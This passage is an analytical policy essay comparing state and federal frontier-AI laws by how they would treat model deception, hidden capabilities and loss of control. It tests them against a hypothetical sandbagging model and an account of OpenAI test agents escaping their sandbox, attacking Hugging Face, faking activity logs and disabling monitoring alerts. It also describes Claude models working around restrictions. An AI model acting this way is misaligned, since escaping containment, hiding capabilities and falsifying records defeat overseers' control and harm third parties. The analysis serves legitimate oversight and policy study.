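Two of the three describe a model acting on its own, which most of the borrowed authorities cover badly. The definition leaves a gap for ordinary hacking, since a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside it because a human is overseeing the model. This is odd because California's legislators listed AI-enabled hacking among their concerns at the start of the same law. The definition's coverage is also nearly the reverse of that in President Trump's 2026 order, whose testing section mentioned only cyber capabilities.

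California's legislators also narrowed the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into it and exempted several risks, such as those from information that is already public and from lawful activity by the federal government.

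The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties bind only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product is therefore not large. It must still report serious incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

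### When deception is reportable and an escape is not

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the model weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
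- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception is reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is the only early warning on the list, because it can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A model's escape is reportable in itself only if someone is hurt, so an escape that causes $900 million of damage but no injuries does not qualify on that basis, while one in which the model takes over a warehouse robot and breaks someone's wrist does. None of the three laws defines "loss of control".

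The deception clause is difficult to apply to the hypothetical model that hides its hacking skill. The model misleads its developer by scoring low on a hacking test, and if a high score would delay its release, the low score also helps it get past a control. The hacking test wasn't designed to elicit deception. But the developer discovers the hiding only by giving the model the same tasks under two descriptions, a comparison that is designed to elicit deception, so a company lawyer could argue that anything it reveals is exempt. The better reading is probably that the exemption covers only deception that the test itself provokes, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting a problem by investigating it.

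The clause fits the Ohio company's model much better, because that model lies to the engineers about its activity records. Since the model is also skilled at hacking, its deception plausibly shows an increased risk of catastrophe. If the company were in Sacramento, it would have to report the model to the state within 15 days, even if no outsider had ever used it. In Ohio, the company is probably beyond the reach of both California and New York. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has no such limit, but the state would struggle to enforce it against a company that does nothing there.

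New York's legislature first passed a broader trigger. The June 2025 version defined safety incidents to include events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025), so an escape that hurt nobody could have qualified. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version has California's narrower wording and a tenth of the fines. No older statute required either change.

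### Published plans instead of prescribed tests

None of the three laws prescribes a particular test. A large developer must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The state can fine a company for breaking the promises in its plan, so the duty to test comes mostly from those promises.

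Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits from 2028 |
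| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Particular tests required | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

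Illinois's audit requirement is the main advance on California's law. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own plan, so a company could pass by promising one easy test for model deception and running it every year.

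### A federal testing program in the Energy Department

Congress has less freedom than a state legislature because it can pass laws only under powers listed in the Constitution. The two main federal bills on frontier testing rely on its power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. Courts read that power broadly, so it does little to limit which hazards a bill can cover.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would create a program in the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as its code, training data and model weights. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

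The program would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Two kinds of incident concern the model's own behavior:

- A *loss-of-control scenario* includes a model that breaks its operators' rules, acts beyond the scope they intended, pursues goals they did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown.
- *Scheming behavior* is behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding true capabilities or trying to subvert oversight.

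Neither definition requires a minimum amount of damage. The second almost perfectly describes the model that solves 9 tasks instead of 31, and officials with the weights could run the comparison themselves. The first is probably too broad. A chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English has behaved "contrary to its instruction", so a tester who counted every such case would learn little about escapes.

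The bill bans developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing program and provide information. A developer that does both could still release a model that performed very poorly in the tests. The Energy Department would report the results to the developer, recommend ways to contain the model, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill authorizes no new money, so the department would have to pay for a large testing program from its existing budget.

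Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The article said this might help the bill get a committee hearing but that industry opposition was expected. As of June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day.

### The FRONTIER Act

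In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led a second bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Much of its language comes from the state laws, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It makes two useful changes to the hazards. It counts help with a cyber weapon alongside help with CBRN weapons, which fills the gap for human-directed hacking, and it makes loss of control a reportable incident even if it does no harm. The deception clause is nearly identical to California's. Developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours.

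The bill also does more to prevent weak safety plans. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for them, and an auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the company's plan and safeguards are good enough for both internal and released models, and would report at least every six months. It would have access to the company's systems, records and staff. To get a license, it would have to show the Under Secretary which benchmarks and methods it planned to use.

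"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple calculation, a model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would reject that gamble, especially those who would bear the damage without sharing the benefits. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, which a specialist in model deception is not well qualified to do.

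The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training took models below the threshold, only Congress could cover them again.

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither that bill nor S. 2938 had become law by early December. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

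### Emergency powers in the two House bills

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would have 10 days after receiving it to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

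The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present even if the disaster is years away, so a Secretary could argue that any model with a present chance of causing a disaster qualifies. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models did, would end before a non-constitutional challenge could begin.

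If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the risk, officials would have to apply them before making the written findings. This would connect the power to stop a model with testing that model, which the June letter did not visibly do. But a Secretary who had published no methods would not have to prepare a technical assessment.

This section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore end the use of borrowed authorities for that purpose. But a future Secretary could still use export controls by citing possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and avoiding the word "catastrophic". A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the restriction.

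The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the same month, would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary. Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful* that in June the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or switch off their models.

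The bill's possible triggers include a model that conceals capabilities or evades shutdown, loss of control, at least 10 deaths, and at least $100 million in economic damage, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Its harm thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, so it apparently wouldn't cover the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

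### An escape that does $2 million of damage

A large developer is testing a model's hacking ability in a sealed environment. The model finds a flaw in the software around it, gets onto the internet and breaks into a company that stores medical bills. Repairing the damage costs $2 million. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not mislead its developer about what it did.

| Definition | Met? | Reason |
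| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic harm (state laws, FRONTIER Act) | No | $2 million is one five-hundredth of $1 billion |
| Reportable loss of control (state laws) | No | No death or bodily injury |
| Reportable loss of control (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | No minimum harm |
| Reportable deception (state laws, FRONTIER Act) | No | The model did not deceive its developer |
| Loss-of-control scenario (S. 2938) | Yes | The model acted beyond its intended scope |
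| Scheming behavior (S. 2938) | Probably not | It broke out but did not try to deceive anyone |
| Economic damage (AI Kill Switch Act) | No | The threshold is $100 million |
| Loss of control (AI Kill Switch Act) | Probably not | The escape began in a structured test |

Of these laws and bills, only the FRONTIER Act would clearly require the developer to report the escape. The escape meets S. 2938's definition, but that bill imposes no duty to report real incidents. Its definition determines what the Energy Department should test for.

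Small changes to the facts would change the answers. If the model had also falsified its logs to hide the escape from the developer, the deception clause would probably apply in all three states. The developer could reply that this happened during a test, but the test was of hacking rather than deception, and a model that breaks into real companies and hides it seems a good example of increased catastrophic risk. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the FRONTIER Act would give the developer a second reason to report. The state laws would not, because they require a death or injury in that case too.

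The escape could matter under the state laws even if it is not a reportable incident. A catastrophic *risk* can exist before any damage occurs, so a developer that takes its own safety plan seriously should reassess the model. If the reassessment covers internal use, the state would get a summary, possibly three months later.

### Objections to the laws

The most serious weakness in the state laws is that they make a loss of control reportable only after it causes injury. An aviation regulator that heard about crashes but not near misses would lose many chances to prevent the next crash. The deception clause and the quarterly summaries help, but they depend on the developer noticing a problem and judging it serious. New York could partly fix this without new legislation, because its office is allowed to add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It is uncertain whether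 the office could use that power to require reports of harmless escapes, since the legislature deliberately wrote a narrower definition.

Critics also say that the state cannot easily check what companies report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of its attorney general. Illinois's audits partly address this problem, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But an honest company with a weak plan breaks none of these rules, so the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be a larger improvement than more reporting.

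Tests for loss of control are still immature, which is a good reason not to make a release depend on passing one particular test but a weaker reason not to test at all. Some checks, such as comparing a model's scores under two descriptions of the same tasks, are already simple. S. 2938 suits an immature science fairly well because it would collect results for several years without making them a condition of release. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

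States also lack access to classified information. California officials, for example, cannot compare a model's advice on nuclear weapons with secret designs or see the NSA's hacking benchmark. This makes states poor judges of some weapons risks. It matters least for model deception, the hazard that federal testing has most often left out, because officials don't need a security clearance to notice that a model has falsified its logs. All three laws let states pass incident reports to the federal government when they need specialist help.

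### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his goal of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warns that the act could be a target. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The department would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and no federal statute yet covers the same subject.

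The states have prepared for a federal standard by allowing officials to accept compliance with federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could conceivably prevent a developer from reporting an otherwise reportable incident to the state.

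The FRONTIER Act would go much further by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, though California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The bill contains no whistleblower protections, but California's would probably survive because they concern what employees may disclose.

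The exchange would be good for reporting harmless escapes, because a developer would have to report them to the federal government, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. But the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have a year to publish their plans. If Congress passed the bill as written, California could lose its right to incident reports up to six months before any federal official began receiving them.

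## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident tested against each law

In July 2026, a real escape closely resembled the invented one with $2 million of damage. OpenAI was testing several models for hacking ability in an isolated environment when they got out, reached the internet and broke into the hosting company Hugging Face to get the test answers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models carrying out an entire attack on an uninvolved company on their own.

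### The escape and its slow discovery

An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the White House had just cleared for wide release, played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages with other agents.
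- **July 5:** After heavy agent activity causes an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident. It closes some of the gaps, and the hacking tests resume.
- **July 8:** Agents get back onto the internet.
- **July 11–13:** Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it.
- **July 19:** An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests.
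- **July 20–21:** OpenAI connects its models to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes the news public.

By this account, OpenAI noticed the problem through its own alert eight days after the attack began. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both accounts, the main break-in had been over for days when OpenAI found out.

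METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. According to Mission Local's account of the findings, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A few agents read the message board and refused to take part.

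The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them had already found the correct answers by cheating in simpler ways. They kept going because they believed the grading software would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to reread the records of its own hacking tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that Anthropic found Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, so they did not have to escape from anything. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of those cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead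 of stopping.

### Three questions for each law

The table shows whether each law could have required a test for this behavior beforehand, whether it required a report afterward, and whether it could have stopped OpenAI from using the models further. The answers reflect the law as of July 2026, except for the FRONTIER Act, which is only a bill.

| Law | Require a test beforehand? | Require a report afterward? | Stop further use? |
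| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Probably not. Section 705 lets the government collect test results but does not plainly let it order tests. | No. The Commerce Department could have asked, but the 2023 reporting duty had ended. | Only in theory. A president might have directed OpenAI's computing power elsewhere under Title I. |
| Emergency powers | No. IEEPA covers threats from abroad, and this one came from an American company. | No, for the same reason. | Not under IEEPA. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act might allow a shutdown, on an untested reading. |
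| Consumer protection | Only after a violation. Rite Aid had to run tests because it had agreed to a settlement. | No. Regulators can demand records, but companies need not volunteer them. | Yes, by court order, once a regulator has proved its case. |
| Executive Order 14409 | No. Testing is voluntary, and the main model had no planned release. | No. The order creates no duty to report such incidents. | No. President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement. |
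| Export control | Not directly. BIS could have asked for tests in return for a license if foreign staff used the model. | No. Breaking into another company's servers is not in itself an export. | Partly. A letter could have barred foreign staff from the model, but not American staff. |
| EU AI Act | Yes for a model on the EU market, since Article 55 covers loss of control. Lawyers dispute whether it covers an internal model. | Probably, if a model on the EU market took part. The Commission treated an earlier OpenAI escape as reportable. | Not in July. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, and a recall does little about an internal model. |
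| State frontier laws | No particular test. California's law, the only one in force, requires a safety plan that covers internal use. | Probably not. A California official said the incident fell below the threshold. | No. California's law provides for fines. |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | In effect, yes. An outside verifier could find a plan without such a test inadequate. | Yes, within 72 hours. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. |
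| Computer-crime law | No. It punishes intrusions and requires no evaluation. | No. It contains no duty to report. | Perhaps, if a victim sued and won an injunction. |

Many of the answers in the table depend on OpenAI having kept its main model in-house. The federal review is an especially clear example. Federal officials had just finished examining GPT-5.6, which was due for wide release on July 9, when agents running on the internal model got back onto the internet on July 8, by OpenAI's timeline. The internal model was of comparable size, but nobody had asked the officials to review it.

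Covino and colleagues recommend clarifying that Order 14409's voluntary framework applies when a company starts using a model internally. This clarification would have given OpenAI an occasion to offer the model for review, though OpenAI could have declined. Because the order's benchmark measures hacking ability, a review would probably have shown officials that the model was very good at hacking. That would have been a reason to examine its behavior closely, but they might not have done so.

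Powers to stop a model mattered less in this case because OpenAI acted on its own once it understood what had happened. It shut down the internal model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. A stronger power would not have helped during the attack, since no official knew whose models were responsible. Such powers would matter more against a developer that wanted to keep using its model.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

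Covino and colleagues find that no federal rule required OpenAI to report the incident, and that it probably fell below the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws. But California's data-breach law requires hacked companies to disclose some breaches, so a company in Hugging Face's position can be required to disclose a breach even when the developer of the attacking model doesn't have to report it.

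Nobody was hurt, so whether the state laws cover the incident depends on their clause about a model that deceives its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment.

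Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyze each element of the clause for the Institute for Law & AI. They agree that the exclusion arguably does not apply. They are less sure that the models deceived anyone, because the facts public in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They consider the last element the hardest to satisfy, since the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and this one caused limited financial damage and no injuries. They conclude that a duty to report was "far from clear".

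Later evidence strengthens the case for a duty. METR reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on is a clear example of model deception. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control, which a lawyer for the state could quote to argue catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyer would answer that a warning about future models doesn't prove that this incident raised the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a court might well agree.

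The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before METR published its findings, but his office later defended the same position to Mission Local, saying the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

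A duty to report would not have made the July disclosure much faster. OpenAI went public two days after its alert, within both California's 15-day deadline and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. A report about late May, when an OpenAI team first saw an agent online without permission, would have been more useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, that sighting could arguably have started the clock about six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and no reporting law can make a company report what it has not recognized.

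A required report would also have contained little detail. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. The fuller account came from OpenAI and from investigators working on terms it had agreed to. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the late-May warning, and they agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs and complained in a second letter that it had not released them.

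### What officials did

With no clear reporting duty to enforce, state officials used older laws. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, including any notes agents wrote for later agents on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Like the inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, these demands could produce a good deal of evidence about loss of control.

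The fifteen attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. This was only a demand, since they had no court order. It was in tension with federal policy, because Order 14409 invites developers to have this same ability tested. The condition is reasonable, because a laboratory that cannot contain a test should not be running it. But if the halt were long, OpenAI would know less about models it still had.

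California took the strongest action. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

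The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. California was the first state with a law written for frontier AI, yet its attorney general used laws not written for AI when a frontier model broke into another company. Public nuisance law suits the facts better in one respect, because a judge can order a company to remove a nuisance before anyone has been injured, while under SB 53 a loss of control is mostly reportable only after an injury.

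Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments while it was developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This consumer deception claim would be much weaker if OpenAI had promised nothing, but the nuisance claim would not, because it rests on the danger to the public.

Bonta also noted OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to what the invented Ohio company's model does, and it fits the deception clause in California's law better than the July attack does. The agents were doing ordinary internal work, so the exclusion for evaluations probably would not apply. The state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

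### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, and it lets victims sue for their losses. If a person had done what the models did, prosecutors would have an easy case. But no one at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, and no court has decided whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks in.

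Cohen and colleagues think a case against a developer is plausible. One part of the act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it any connection to outside networks could be reckless. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

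The trouble with this argument is that the statute applies recklessness to the damage, while the access must still be intentional. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not intend so much harm, whereas OpenAI intended its models to stay where they were. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues more simply that the act requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI intended the hack. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May and kept testing. That suggests carelessness, which would help in a negligence suit, but it does not show that OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm should be an offense.

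None of this law requires an evaluation, but it can influence how developers run one. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a model's safeguards, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because the record could be a defense against a charge of recklessness. A cautious company might instead stop testing models with their safeguards off, and the act gives it no reason to prefer documented testing. President Trump added some pressure in Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

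### Why a hacking test exposed a loss of control

The test, called ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it removed the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with a great deal of reasoning time were stuck on problems that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI had put agents that were highly skilled at hacking under pressure to reach a goal they could not reach honestly. Someone designing a test for loss of control would have done roughly the same, but would also have put a fake Hugging Face inside the closed environment and monitored the agents.

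OpenAI did not monitor these tests closely enough. It had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not use it on the tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The incident gives some support to narrow testing. A government that could ask only about hacking would have had good reason to request this test, which revealed a loss of control that no question about honesty had. This was partly because safeguards were missing. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. An official who tested only the public version might well have seen nothing unusual. Government tests of hacking ability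 had also given some warning. OpenAI (2026) cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex attacks over long periods.

Narrow testing is weak because it relies on a score. OpenAI's grading software apparently gave credit for a correct answer however the agent had found it, so an official who received only the score would have learned nothing about the escape. The score would also have been a poor measure of hacking ability, because the agent got credit for copying answers but none for breaking into Hugging Face, which took far more skill.

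ExploitGym had reported a milder version of this problem. GPT-5.5 captured 210 answers in its tests, but only 120 counted, because the model had reached the other 90 through a flaw different from the one assigned (*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a post on a personal blog). Excluding those 90 makes sense for measuring one skill. They are also 43% of the total, and in each, the model went outside its assignment to get a result. Using the wrong flaw in a practice program is much less serious than attacking a real company, but someone studying behavior would have wanted to read those 90 records first.

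Anthropic's July discovery supports the same conclusion, since the evidence sat unnoticed in its test records until somebody reread them. For loss of control, officials' access to the full record of a test may matter more than whether a law names the hazard. An agency whose authority covers only hacking has good reason to ask for that record, because it cannot interpret a score without knowing how the model achieved it. Under President Biden's 2023 reporting duty, a company might have sent only the score.

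OpenAI has since built a test that uses the ExploitGym tasks to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it. The tasks were available before July, so the company could have counted these attacks from the start.

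## How much of the narrowing is due to the law

No law kept OpenAI from measuring its models' attacks on surrounding systems sooner. Government testers have also not tested for loss of control and model deception when their legal authority allowed it. A gap in testing that matches the wording of a statute may therefore have another cause. Officials may not have wanted to test for the hazard, may not have known how to measure it, or may have given the work to an agency with other skills.

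### Political choice

President Biden based his 2023 reporting duty on a Korean War supply statute, yet he defined dangerous models partly by their ability to evade human control through deception. President Trump cited no statute for the testing in his 2026 order and mentioned only cyber capabilities. If statutes were the main cause of narrow testing, one would expect Biden's duty to be the narrower of the two.

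The comparison shows that officials can name loss of control under a law about something else, and can ignore it when no statute restricts them. It shows little more than that, because the orders came from different presidents at different times, and by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had made hacking the pressing worry. Naming a hazard in a definition also commits officials to little. Biden left deception out of his interim list of test results, and no court ever ruled on how much his officials could ask for.

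The law may also have narrowed Trump's order indirectly, because his weak grounds for compulsory vetting left him dependent on developers' consent.

Two other pairs of documents allow a cleaner comparison, because each pair holds one of the suspected causes roughly constant.

| Documents compared | Roughly the same | Different | Missing from the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's reporting duty; the cloud-computing rule | President and underlying order | Statute | Biological weapons and deception, in describing dangerous models |
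| Biden's October 2024 memorandum; Trump's 2026 order | Voluntary testing | President | Weapons and autonomous behavior, as subjects for testing |

The first pair suggests that the law had an effect, since the emergency behind the cloud rule was about hacking.

The second pair suggests that politics had at least as large an effect as the law. Neither comparison is perfect, because models also became much better at hacking between October 2024 and June 2026.

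### The state of measurement

An official who wanted to test for loss of control might not have found a good test. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined in *Bench-2-CoP* how well public benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks and had an AI model label each one with any of 22 capabilities and tendencies from the Code that applied. They chose the model after comparing its labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

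They then grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks. One question can count toward several.

| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. The 0.4% figure overstates even the limited coverage there was, because 813 of the 844 questions concerned "misalignment" and mostly came from philosophy exams, which a model can answer by knowing what philosophers wrote. The figure for manipulation is also too high. It includes ordinary factual questions, which were counted because a wrong answer was treated as a made-up one.

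Given the other rows, this only weakly supports the measurement explanation. Only 31 questions tested offensive hacking directly and only 17 tested CBRN knowledge, but governments test for both, using tests they built or commissioned. Trump ordered a new hacking benchmark and could have ordered one on deception too, so a shortage of public benchmarks can't explain why he chose hacking and not deception.

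The study also provides little evidence about specialist tests. Prandi and colleagues left out confidential evaluations and a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The study looked at general-knowledge exams, which are unlikely to test whether a model would escape.

Specialist tests of loss of control do exist, but their results may be hard to trust. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the authors independently graded each study on three questions:

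- Does it measure the property it claims to measure?
- Does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- Would the result hold outside the experiment?

The possible grades were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A study's evidence was rated speculative if it received even one "insufficient", weak if most of its grades were "caution", and strong if most were "reasonable". The studies of each property were then combined.

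Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, which had the most studies. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because its two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so a "weakly plausible" danger is not necessarily unlikely.

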